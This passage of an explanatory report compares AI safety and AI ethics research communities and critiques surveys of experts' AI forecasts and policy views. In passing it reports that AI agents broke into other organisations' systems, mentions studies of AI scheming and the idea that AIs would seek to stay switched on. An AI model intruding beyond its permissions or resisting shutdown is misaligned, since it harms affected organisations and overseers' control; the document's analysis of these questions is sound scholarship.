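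A four-month pilot can't examine everything, and other auditors could take on the rest. OpenAI also supports two California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. If such standards cover only models, an auditor could approve a company that takes 83 days to report a break-in.

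## AI safety and AI ethics as separate research communities

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics disagree about which harms deserve attention, whereas safety engineers and machine-learning researchers agree that accidents are the problem but look for their causes in different places. AI safety researchers mostly worry that people will lose control of very capable systems, while AI ethics researchers mostly worry about what companies and governments already do to people with the systems they have. The AI safety and AI ethics communities each have their own conferences and favourite remedies, and people in both have complained that the other side's work is of little use.

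### Control and justice

Suppose a company trains a hiring program on the CVs of its past employees, who were mostly white men from famous universities, and the program gives everyone else lower scores. A safety researcher would probably say that the program had learned the wrong goal, because it was meant to find good workers but found people who resembled past employees. That researcher would propose a better-specified goal, better data and more tests. An ethics researcher would say that the program had accurately reproduced an unfair system, and would ask who decided to automate hiring, whether rejected applicants can appeal, and whether the company should use such a program at all.

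Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe AI safety as concerned with a problem of control and AI ethics with a problem of justice. They trace the safety tradition to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned those worries into a technical research programme. The ethics tradition draws on applied ethics, critical theory (which studies how power works through institutions) and the social study of science and technology.

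The two communities also propose different remedies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper to up to three categories.

| | AI safety papers | AI ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common remedies | Making models withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs | Fairness, justice and inclusive design |
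| Other common remedies | Monitoring and testing, studying a model's inner workings, teaching it what people want | Audits, legal rules, designs that suit the people who use them |
| Why explain a model's decisions | To prevent failures | To make somebody answerable when it fails |
| Rare or absent | Asking affected people to help design the system | Monitoring a model's written reasoning |

Some of this contrast comes from how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers. All the ethics papers came from two conferences, one of which has "fairness" in its name, while most of the safety papers came from a list of AI companies, institutes and individual researchers. Researchers also tend to write about their specialty, so these papers don't show which remedy they would rank first.

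The two communities also have much in common, despite their disagreements. Both study how to teach AI systems human values, and both worry about misleading benchmarks and the lack of international coordination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of safety and ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety abstracts have moved closer to ethics abstracts. They add that this may only reflect AI writing tools making all academic prose sound the same.

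### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller asked whether the two communities work together. They searched 102,329 papers, from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search returned many unrelated papers, so they used a language model to keep only those mainly about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and about 10% both.

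They then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. Their main finding is that 83.1% of the links joined people in the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

Mixed authors, whose papers contained both safety and ethics terms, made up 51% of the network. The published percentages imply 36 links between the camps and 77 within ethics for every 100 within safety. Links within a camp therefore make up 177 of 213, or 83.1%, which leaves no links for a third group. Roytburg and Miller must have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or counted each of them in one of the two camps. If they left them out, the 83.1% figure covers less than half of the network and excludes the people most likely to cross the divide.

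If everyone in the two camps chose partners at random, a little over half of the links would be between members of the same camp. Roytburg and Miller report that the actual share is far higher than random relabelling would produce. But random relabelling is too easy a test, because the same papers determine both who is linked and which camp each person belongs to.

An invented example shows the effect. Each author writes three papers with random partners, each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and authors belong to the camp in which they have written more. Two people who wrote a safety paper together each have a 75% chance of ending up in the safety camp, so they will be in the same camp 62.5% of the time, although neither had a preference. The actual figure of 83.1% is well above that, so the separation is probably real, but smaller than 83.1% suggests.

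Roytburg and Miller's other widely quoted result is weaker. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, but the detailed results are about authors. Of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, 88.1% ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, and 77.0% when they rewired the co-author links at random but kept each author's number of links the same. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people with many co-authors, as one would expect in almost any research network.

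Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, which suggests some separation. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. The ethics community seems to be a loose collection of groups, some of them no closer to each other than to safety researchers.

Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the words in their papers, which is the main limitation of using their study to judge whether experts' fields bias them. The study puts a sociologist and a computer scientist in the same camp if both write about biased hiring software, and everyone in it had published at a computing conference. The network shows that people who work on different topics rarely write together, but not whether their training led them to those topics.

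### How the safety community forms its beliefs

The communication researcher Shazeda Ahmed said in an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that most members of the AI safety community had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. She added that many had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

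In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton study how the AI safety community came to agree. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine four kinds of activity that hold it together.

- Career advisers and web forums bring people in. The career service 80,000 Hours recommends problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and lists jobs working on them. On the forums, members post research without formal review and quickly build on one another's ideas.
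- Forecasters estimate how AI will develop.
- Researchers write papers on how to make AI systems safer.
- Prize competitions reward work on questions that the sponsors have chosen.

A student can learn about an AI risk in a campus reading group, find a job through a career service and then write papers that attract more students. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. This could explain why a physicist and a philosopher recommend the same alignment research, though neither studied alignment at university.

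Their study is interpretive. They began with the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived charity backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, then read the community's writing and interviewed its members. Starting there probably led them to the part of the field closest to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. Ethics researchers have their own reading lists, conferences and funders, so the study doesn't show whether they form their beliefs more independently.

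How a belief spreads does not settle whether it is true. Ahmed told Overthink that many of the community's fears were speculative. Some are less speculative now that OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into other organisations' systems, though such break-ins are far less serious than human extinction.

The AI safety community does not seem to have replied much. When somebody posted the paper's abstract on a community forum, a reader complained that the main point was hard to find, and hardly anyone discussed the argument. But some people close to the community have made similar criticisms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a 2023 post by David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, who had asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine-learning conferences. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already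 worked with them.

AI safety researchers have a decent reason for avoiding academic journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Researchers who expect AGI within two years will not want to wait that long, especially when peer review in computer science is often poor and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT.

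Working quickly also has drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, keep reinventing existing methods. In 2025, a group of researchers warned that studies of AI "scheming" could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language fifty years ago. They worried that people who already fear rogue AI will tend to see it in ambiguous results, and that a small group of friends and colleagues will not correct one another. This is much like disciplinary bias, except that the shared habits come from a social circle rather than academic training.

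Funding may also hold the AI safety community together. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has spent more than $205 million on the field since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. However, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023.

Grants seem to be a poor explanation for interpretability's popularity. The field received only about $1 million in grants, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that it attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. This casts some doubt on a common explanation, shared by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He blames the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. However, AI companies also pay for such research themselves.

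### The charge that engineers leave society out

The best-known criticism of engineers who work on social problems is about fairness rather than extinction. Some American courts use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) uses these risk scores to illustrate five "traps" for researchers who try to make such software fair.

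- The framing trap is to study the software without the people who use it. Suppose that it recommends jail for 30% of black defendants and 30% of white ones. If judges ignore half of the recommendations for white defendants but only a sixth of those for black defendants, they will jail 15% of one group and 25% of the other.
- The portability trap is to move a solution from one setting to another. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, but a definition of fairness that suits a job application may not suit a court.
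- The formalism trap is to assume that a formula can capture what fairness means.
- The ripple effect trap is to forget that a tool changes the people around it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or pay less attention to rehabilitation because nobody has a number for it.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be a piece of technology. Selbst and colleagues link this one to the law of the instrument.

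The formalism trap caused an argument about the COMPAS risk score. Journalists at ProPublica said the score was unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that it was equally accurate for each group.

Both sides can be right. In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. The software labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as dangerous, and 80% of those labels are correct in each group. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Mathematicians can show that the two standards conflict, but somebody still has to decide which matters more in a courtroom.

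Selbst and colleagues think computer scientists fall into these traps partly because of their education. On the first day of a typical course, students learn abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. This is a clear account of how training could produce disciplinary framing, but it rests on the team's experience and not on a study of students. Two of the five worked in computer science departments, and the team presented the paper as criticism of their own research.

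The researchers they criticised were trying to prevent discrimination, so by topic they belonged to AI ethics, and Roytburg and Miller's keywords would group them with their critics. Researchers from different disciplines can therefore disagree within one community, and a map of safety and ethics would not show that disagreement.

Engineers complain in return that ethics researchers call for justice or inclusion without saying what to build, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. This complaint partly applies to Selbst and colleagues. They admit that nobody can design for every social circumstance and advise engineers to include at least one social element, such as how judges respond to an algorithm's scores, but an engineer could reasonably ask which element to include.

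Many ethics proposals are specific enough that a government could write them into law next year, such as independent audits, a right of appeal and a ban on police use of face recognition. They seem vague only to someone who expects instructions for a programmer. Ahmed thinks the goals of safety research are also vague, so much so that it is hard to point to a success.

Ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller describe this argument without testing it. Testing it would require knowing what the donors and researchers would otherwise have done. A donor who stopped worrying about extinction might pay for work on biased hiring software, or might go back to buying malaria nets.

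### Who gets to define AI safety

The dispute affects laws because governments have written "safety" into them. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for safe systems and included discrimination among the harms to prevent. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet either document's definition of safety and fail the other's. Wang thinks this looseness helps different groups work together, since each can support "safety" and mean something different by it.

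In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a single broad definition under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. They reject definitions that cover only catastrophes because these leave out bias, privacy and misinformation. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work and many proposals for regulation. Their concern is practical, since a field's boundaries help decide whose research gets funded and which experts governments consult.

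Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would probably give ministers a wider range of advice. It might not satisfy ethics researchers, because they would have to describe their work as harm prevention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit that description well. For example, even if a welfare office's software never made a mistake, people could still object that nobody had asked them whether a machine should decide their claims.

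Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think cooperating on particular problems is more realistic for the two communities than agreeing on first principles. They describe three less useful responses to the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, or sharing a conference while working separately. They also worry that if the communities divide the work neatly between them, problems that involve both subjects may be neglected. They would like the communities to test AI systems and write standards together. They admit that this will not help when one side's solution rules out the other's, and that someone will then have to negotiate.

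## What surveys show when experts from different fields answer the same questions

Unlike published papers, surveys let researchers ask everyone the same questions. Several research teams have surveyed AI experts this way in recent years, but only one of the surveys covered here compares economists with AI experts on both forecasts and policies.

### Economists and AI experts on growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

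Participants read about three scenarios for how AI might develop by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Participants estimated the chance of each scenario and then forecast what would happen to the economy. The table gives the average chance of moderate or rapid progress and the median of the other forecasts.

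| | Chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 | Yearly US growth in 2045–49 | Yearly growth in 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same chance of substantial AI progress, but they disagreed about how fast the economy would grow if progress were rapid. Economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, which would double an economy in about 20 years, while AI experts forecast 5.3%, which would double it in about 13.

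These forecasts bear on Steven Byrnes's complaint that economists can't take AGI seriously. The rapid scenario is fairly close to what he means by AGI, which he expects to bring growth far above 100% a year. Economists who assumed that scenario still forecast growth a little below that of the post-war boom, which could reflect the blind spot he describes. But the AI experts' forecast is much closer to the economists' than to his, and no group's median came near the 30% a year that some researchers discuss. Training in economics might explain the gap between 3.5% and 5.3%, but it can't explain why the other groups also rejected explosive growth.

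In their written reasons, the economists most often said that businesses take a long time to adopt new technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues suspect that their survey made people more cautious by prominently showing past figures beside each question. That would have affected all four groups.

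Only the economists were chosen by discipline. They had doctorates in economics or a related subject, while the AI experts qualified by where they worked. Of the AI experts, 27 came from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar bodies, whose staff may have studied law or politics. An economist employed by an AI company could be counted as an economist. The 1.8-point gap in growth forecasts could therefore reflect differences in employer as easily as differences in training.

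Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, calls the participants "leading economists", but only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and continent made little difference. Karger and colleagues could not adjust for the possibility that economists willing to spend eight hours forecasting AI take it more seriously than other economists do.

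### Support for six policies

Karger and colleagues also described six policies and asked whether the United States should adopt each one. The table shows the percentage of each group that said yes.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers in industries at high risk of automation | 71.8 | 69.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
| Higher unemployment benefits for the same workers | 62.3 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
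| A "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI, at about $120 billion a year | 55.8 | 34.6 | 21.1 | 44.6 |
| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult citizen | 37.4 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| A tax on the electricity that the largest AI operators use | 30.5 | 42.3 | 44.7 | 55.2 |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 57.1 |

The widest gap was between economists and the public over guaranteed jobs. Economists and AI experts were within seven points of each other on retraining, unemployment benefits and basic income. They were about 21 points apart on guaranteed jobs and on the Manhattan Project, which is probably too large a gap to be due to chance, even in groups this small. The 12-point gap over the electricity tax could easily be due to chance.

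Economists supported the tax less than any other group did, and they supported the programme to spend $120 billion a year on AI far more than the AI experts did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if experts simply favoured the tools of their own field. The AI experts were less supportive even though they expected the programme to add more to growth, at least 0.4 percentage points a year compared with the economists' 0.3.

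Neither result is a clean test of the law of the instrument. Economists who like Pigouvian taxes want to tax harm, and a data centre's electricity use is a poor measure of the harm its AI does. Almost half of the AI experts worked on policy, and some of them may think AI is already advancing too fast. Still, a simple version of the law predicts the wrong answer in both cases.

The job guarantee is more revealing, because economists and AI experts expected almost the same results from it. Both groups thought it would do nothing for growth in normal conditions and would bring roughly one percent of adults into the labour force, or two percent if AI advanced rapidly. Yet AI experts were two and a half times as likely to support it. Several economists objected that the government would create "make-work" and draw people away from more productive jobs. Economists may have learned to distrust such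 schemes by studying economics, or people who distrust them may be more likely to become economists. Economists may also care more about waste than AI experts do.

Economists' support for higher unemployment benefits also depended little on these forecasts. They expected the policy to have no effect on growth or the labour force, but 62% backed it, some because they thought it would keep society stable. So experts' economic forecasts poorly predict which remedies they will support.

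All six policies concern jobs, income, taxes or spending. Karger and colleagues did not ask about licences, liability, safety tests or limits on training powerful models, so their survey can't show whether economists prefer a tax to a licence, or whether lawyers prefer a lawsuit to either. They also asked for a yes or no on each policy instead of a ranking, so someone who thought retraining was barely worthwhile and someone who thought it was the best available remedy would both have said yes.

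### Disagreement inside each group

Karger and colleagues conclude that opinions vary more within each group than between groups. This is clear in the forecasts of what share of adults will be in the labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The median economist and the median AI expert differed by one percentage point, but the middle half of the economists' answers ranged from 50% to 60%, and the middle half of the AI experts' from 44% to 61%.

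For long-run growth, the conclusion holds for the AI experts but not for the economists, who do look like a group with a shared view. In the same scenario, the middle half of the AI experts gave answers from 3.1% to 10%, a far wider range than the gap between the two groups. The middle half of the economists gave answers from 3.0% to 4.5%, which excludes the typical AI expert's answer of 5.3%.

About a quarter of the economists disagreed with that view and expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 if AI advanced rapidly, compared with 36% of the AI experts. These economists' median forecast for the labour force in 2050 was 46.6% of adults, while the other economists' was 58%. This 11-point gap is much larger than any gap between economists and another group on the same question, although the smaller group of economists had only 15 people.

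### Whether economists disagree about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. One of Byrnes's readers made a similar point about economists. Karger and colleagues tested this idea by dividing the spread in the economists' forecasts into four sources. The spread is how much outcomes would vary if one repeatedly picked an economist at random and then picked an outcome at random from the range that economist considers possible. The figures below are for growth in 2030.

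| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth, even at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree with one another about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure how fast AI will progress | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree with one another about how fast AI will progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement, and nearly all of the disagreement is about the economy. Karger and colleagues take this as evidence against Cunningham, and it is fairly good evidence when the forecasts are made by economists.

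The 0.3% can't be assumed to hold in the wider debate about AI, because disagreement about AI progress adds much to the spread of growth forecasts only if people think that progress will change growth a lot. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.5% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. One puts the chance of rapid progress at 7% and the other at 20%, roughly the group's 25th and 75th percentile answers. Their overall forecasts would differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. If both expected rapid progress to bring growth of 30%, the same disagreement would put their forecasts 3.6 points apart. So Cunningham could still be right about people who expect explosive growth.

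The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress may disagree only about AI, but the method counts this as a disagreement about the economy. The error is probably modest, because economists expected growth in 2030 to be 0.6 points higher under moderate progress than under slow progress. Karger and colleagues mention another source of error. Two people could both imagine rapid progress, one with capable robots and one without, and so make different forecasts for reasons unrelated to economics.

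The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances. By late 2026, AI was near the level that the slow scenario describes for 2030, at least in software, so the economists' 39% chance of slow progress now looks too high. But their growth forecasts may not have changed much. A separate panel that answered similar questions in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely but made about the same economic forecasts.

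### Specialists and superforecasters on catastrophe

Growth forecasts give little information about danger. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which published its results in 2023, forecast danger directly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. About half of the 170 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or biological catastrophes. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone argued and forecast again.

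Saeri and colleagues quote an estimate from the tournament of roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. They also cite its finding that experts on a danger often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The two groups also disagreed substantially about biological catastrophes. Because biologists' forecasts showed a similar pattern, computer science is unlikely to explain the gap over AI. Studying a danger may make people more afraid of it, or people may choose to study a danger because they already fear it. Specialists may also know more about the danger than generalists do.

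The tournament's organisers grouped the experts by the danger they studied rather than by academic discipline, so an AI specialist could have been a computer scientist or a philosopher. The results allow a comparison between AI specialists and other experts, but they can't separate the effect of a degree from the effect of a research topic.

Some of the same researchers later tried to find out why people disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a project run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what divides them. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. All of the worried participants were experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics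 were superforecasters.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is much wider than it would be between an average expert and an average superforecaster. Their views hardly converged over months of discussion, which is more informative than the size of the gap. If specialists were worried only because they had read arguments that generalists had not, the discussion should have closed much of the gap.

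As forecasts, both exercises are now history, because nobody in them had seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### AI researchers with similar training

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in it for at least a year, and grouped them by job. Most had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with these averages.

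| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People with much the same technical background disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI is, so training in machine learning evidently doesn't determine a person's view. But there were almost certainly only seven safety researchers, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. Most of them had also been through the same fellowship in Cambridge, which supported the survey. Their answers may therefore reflect the views of that fellowship's members rather than those of safety researchers elsewhere.

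Comparing academics with industry researchers is a somewhat better test of whether employers shape opinion, though only 14 industry researchers seem to have answered. The two groups mostly gave similar answers. Industry researchers were a little more likely to think people overstate the risks, but also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. About 63% of participants had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue some of the same aims, such as staying switched on. Participants who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who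 already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

Field's survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that a lack of information explains scepticism. The reading took less than five minutes, whereas the judges whose decisions changed after a course in economics had studied it for two weeks. Also, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage.

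### How the question changes the answer

Saeri and colleagues surveyed a much larger and more varied group, 272 people who worked on AI risk in research, policy, ethics and other areas. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. After three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%.

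These figures are hard to compare with the tournament's because "catastrophe" was defined much more broadly, as either over a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. At the value American regulators put on a life, a million deaths would cost a hundred times the financial threshold. An economist thinking about money and a doctor thinking about deaths could therefore give the same risk very different probabilities without disagreeing about what might happen. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match and that experts may have focused on one kind of harm.

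Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own subject. A second question provides a rough check, because all the experts could name the three risks that worried them most, whatever their speciality. Weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and dangerous AI capabilities ranked near the top on both questions. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among all the experts' worries but only twentieth when specialists rated its severity, the opposite of what we would expect if specialists always exaggerated.

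Saeri and colleagues recruited people with different kinds of expertise, but their main results do not compare experts by discipline. They collected demographic details and published their data, so others may be able to make some comparisons. The researchers did not ask which remedies would work, and they suggest another Delphi study on that question.

The largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It analysed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people reply in their own words. About 11% mentioned malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment or control.

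O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as evidence that extinction gets too much attention. The figure does show that few researchers think of extinction first, but many may still take it seriously. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is happening now. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also cites an earlier survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. The surveys sampled different groups, but much of the difference in their results must come from the questions.

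People who design surveys also come from particular disciplines. O'Donovan's team works in a department that studies science and society, and it objects to asking researchers for probabilities because this hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, helped run both the adversarial collaboration and the survey of economists, which asked for probabilities. Like Abraham Kaplan's psychologists choosing pilots, each team measured opinion with the method it knew. A minister who read only one team's work would get a very different idea of what AI researchers fear from a minister who read only the other's.

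O'Donovan and colleagues invited computer scientists, scientists from other fields who use AI, and social scientists who study it to take their survey. They compared respondents by gender, employer and opinions, but not by field, which could have been the first large-scale test of whether these groups fear different things. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much, and more likely to worry about hype (7% compared with 4%). 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics said AI companies should need permission to train on people's work, a question on which one might expect self-interest to matter most.

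Researchers' expectations about AI predicted their worries better than whether they worked for a company or a university, at least on these questions. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. In the first group, 2% named hype, compared with 10% in the second.

Two thirds of the researchers also agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do. They may have meant moral responsibility rather than strict liability, but their answer suggests that the profession doesn't see every problem as a technical one.

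### Whether anyone can design a complex system

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper from the business school INSEAD, offers an explanation that doesn't mention academic fields. To find where the two sides disagree, it uses several language models to break down the arguments that well-known optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The models sort each argument's premises into definitions, facts, claims about causes, and moral judgements.

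Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree over whether people can design a complex system to behave as intended. Optimists tend to think that engineers can make AI safe much as they do other machines, by finding and fixing faults. Pessimists think that the system's important behaviour emerges from the interaction of its parts, in ways its makers neither chose nor foresaw. The first view gives little reason to stop building, while the second gives reason to doubt that more testing is enough. Field found a similar division between researchers who see AI as a tool that people control and those who see it as an agent that people may not control.

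The two sides disagree about whether theories based on past technologies still apply to AI's effect on jobs. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey assumed they do when they compared AI with electricity and personal computers.

According to *Why They Disagree*, moral values play little part in either dispute. That may be true of forecasts, but it is less plausible for remedies. Economists and AI experts expected similar results from a job guarantee and still disagreed about whether to have one. Saeri and colleagues also think their experts' disagreements over who is responsible for AI risks are largely about values, because more data would not settle how to divide the blame between a company that builds a model and one that supplies its computers.

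The paper analyses what people said in public and makes no claim about why they said it. Guests on a popular podcast are also unusually confident and practised speakers, and they may give the arguments that persuade listeners rather than the ones that persuaded them. Beliefs about design, like expectations about AI, could also come from a person's field. A civil engineer whose bridges stay up has good reason to trust design, while an ecologist has seen many attempts to manage nature go wrong. Researchers could test this by asking civil engineering and ecology students how much they trust the design of complex systems, before and after their degrees.
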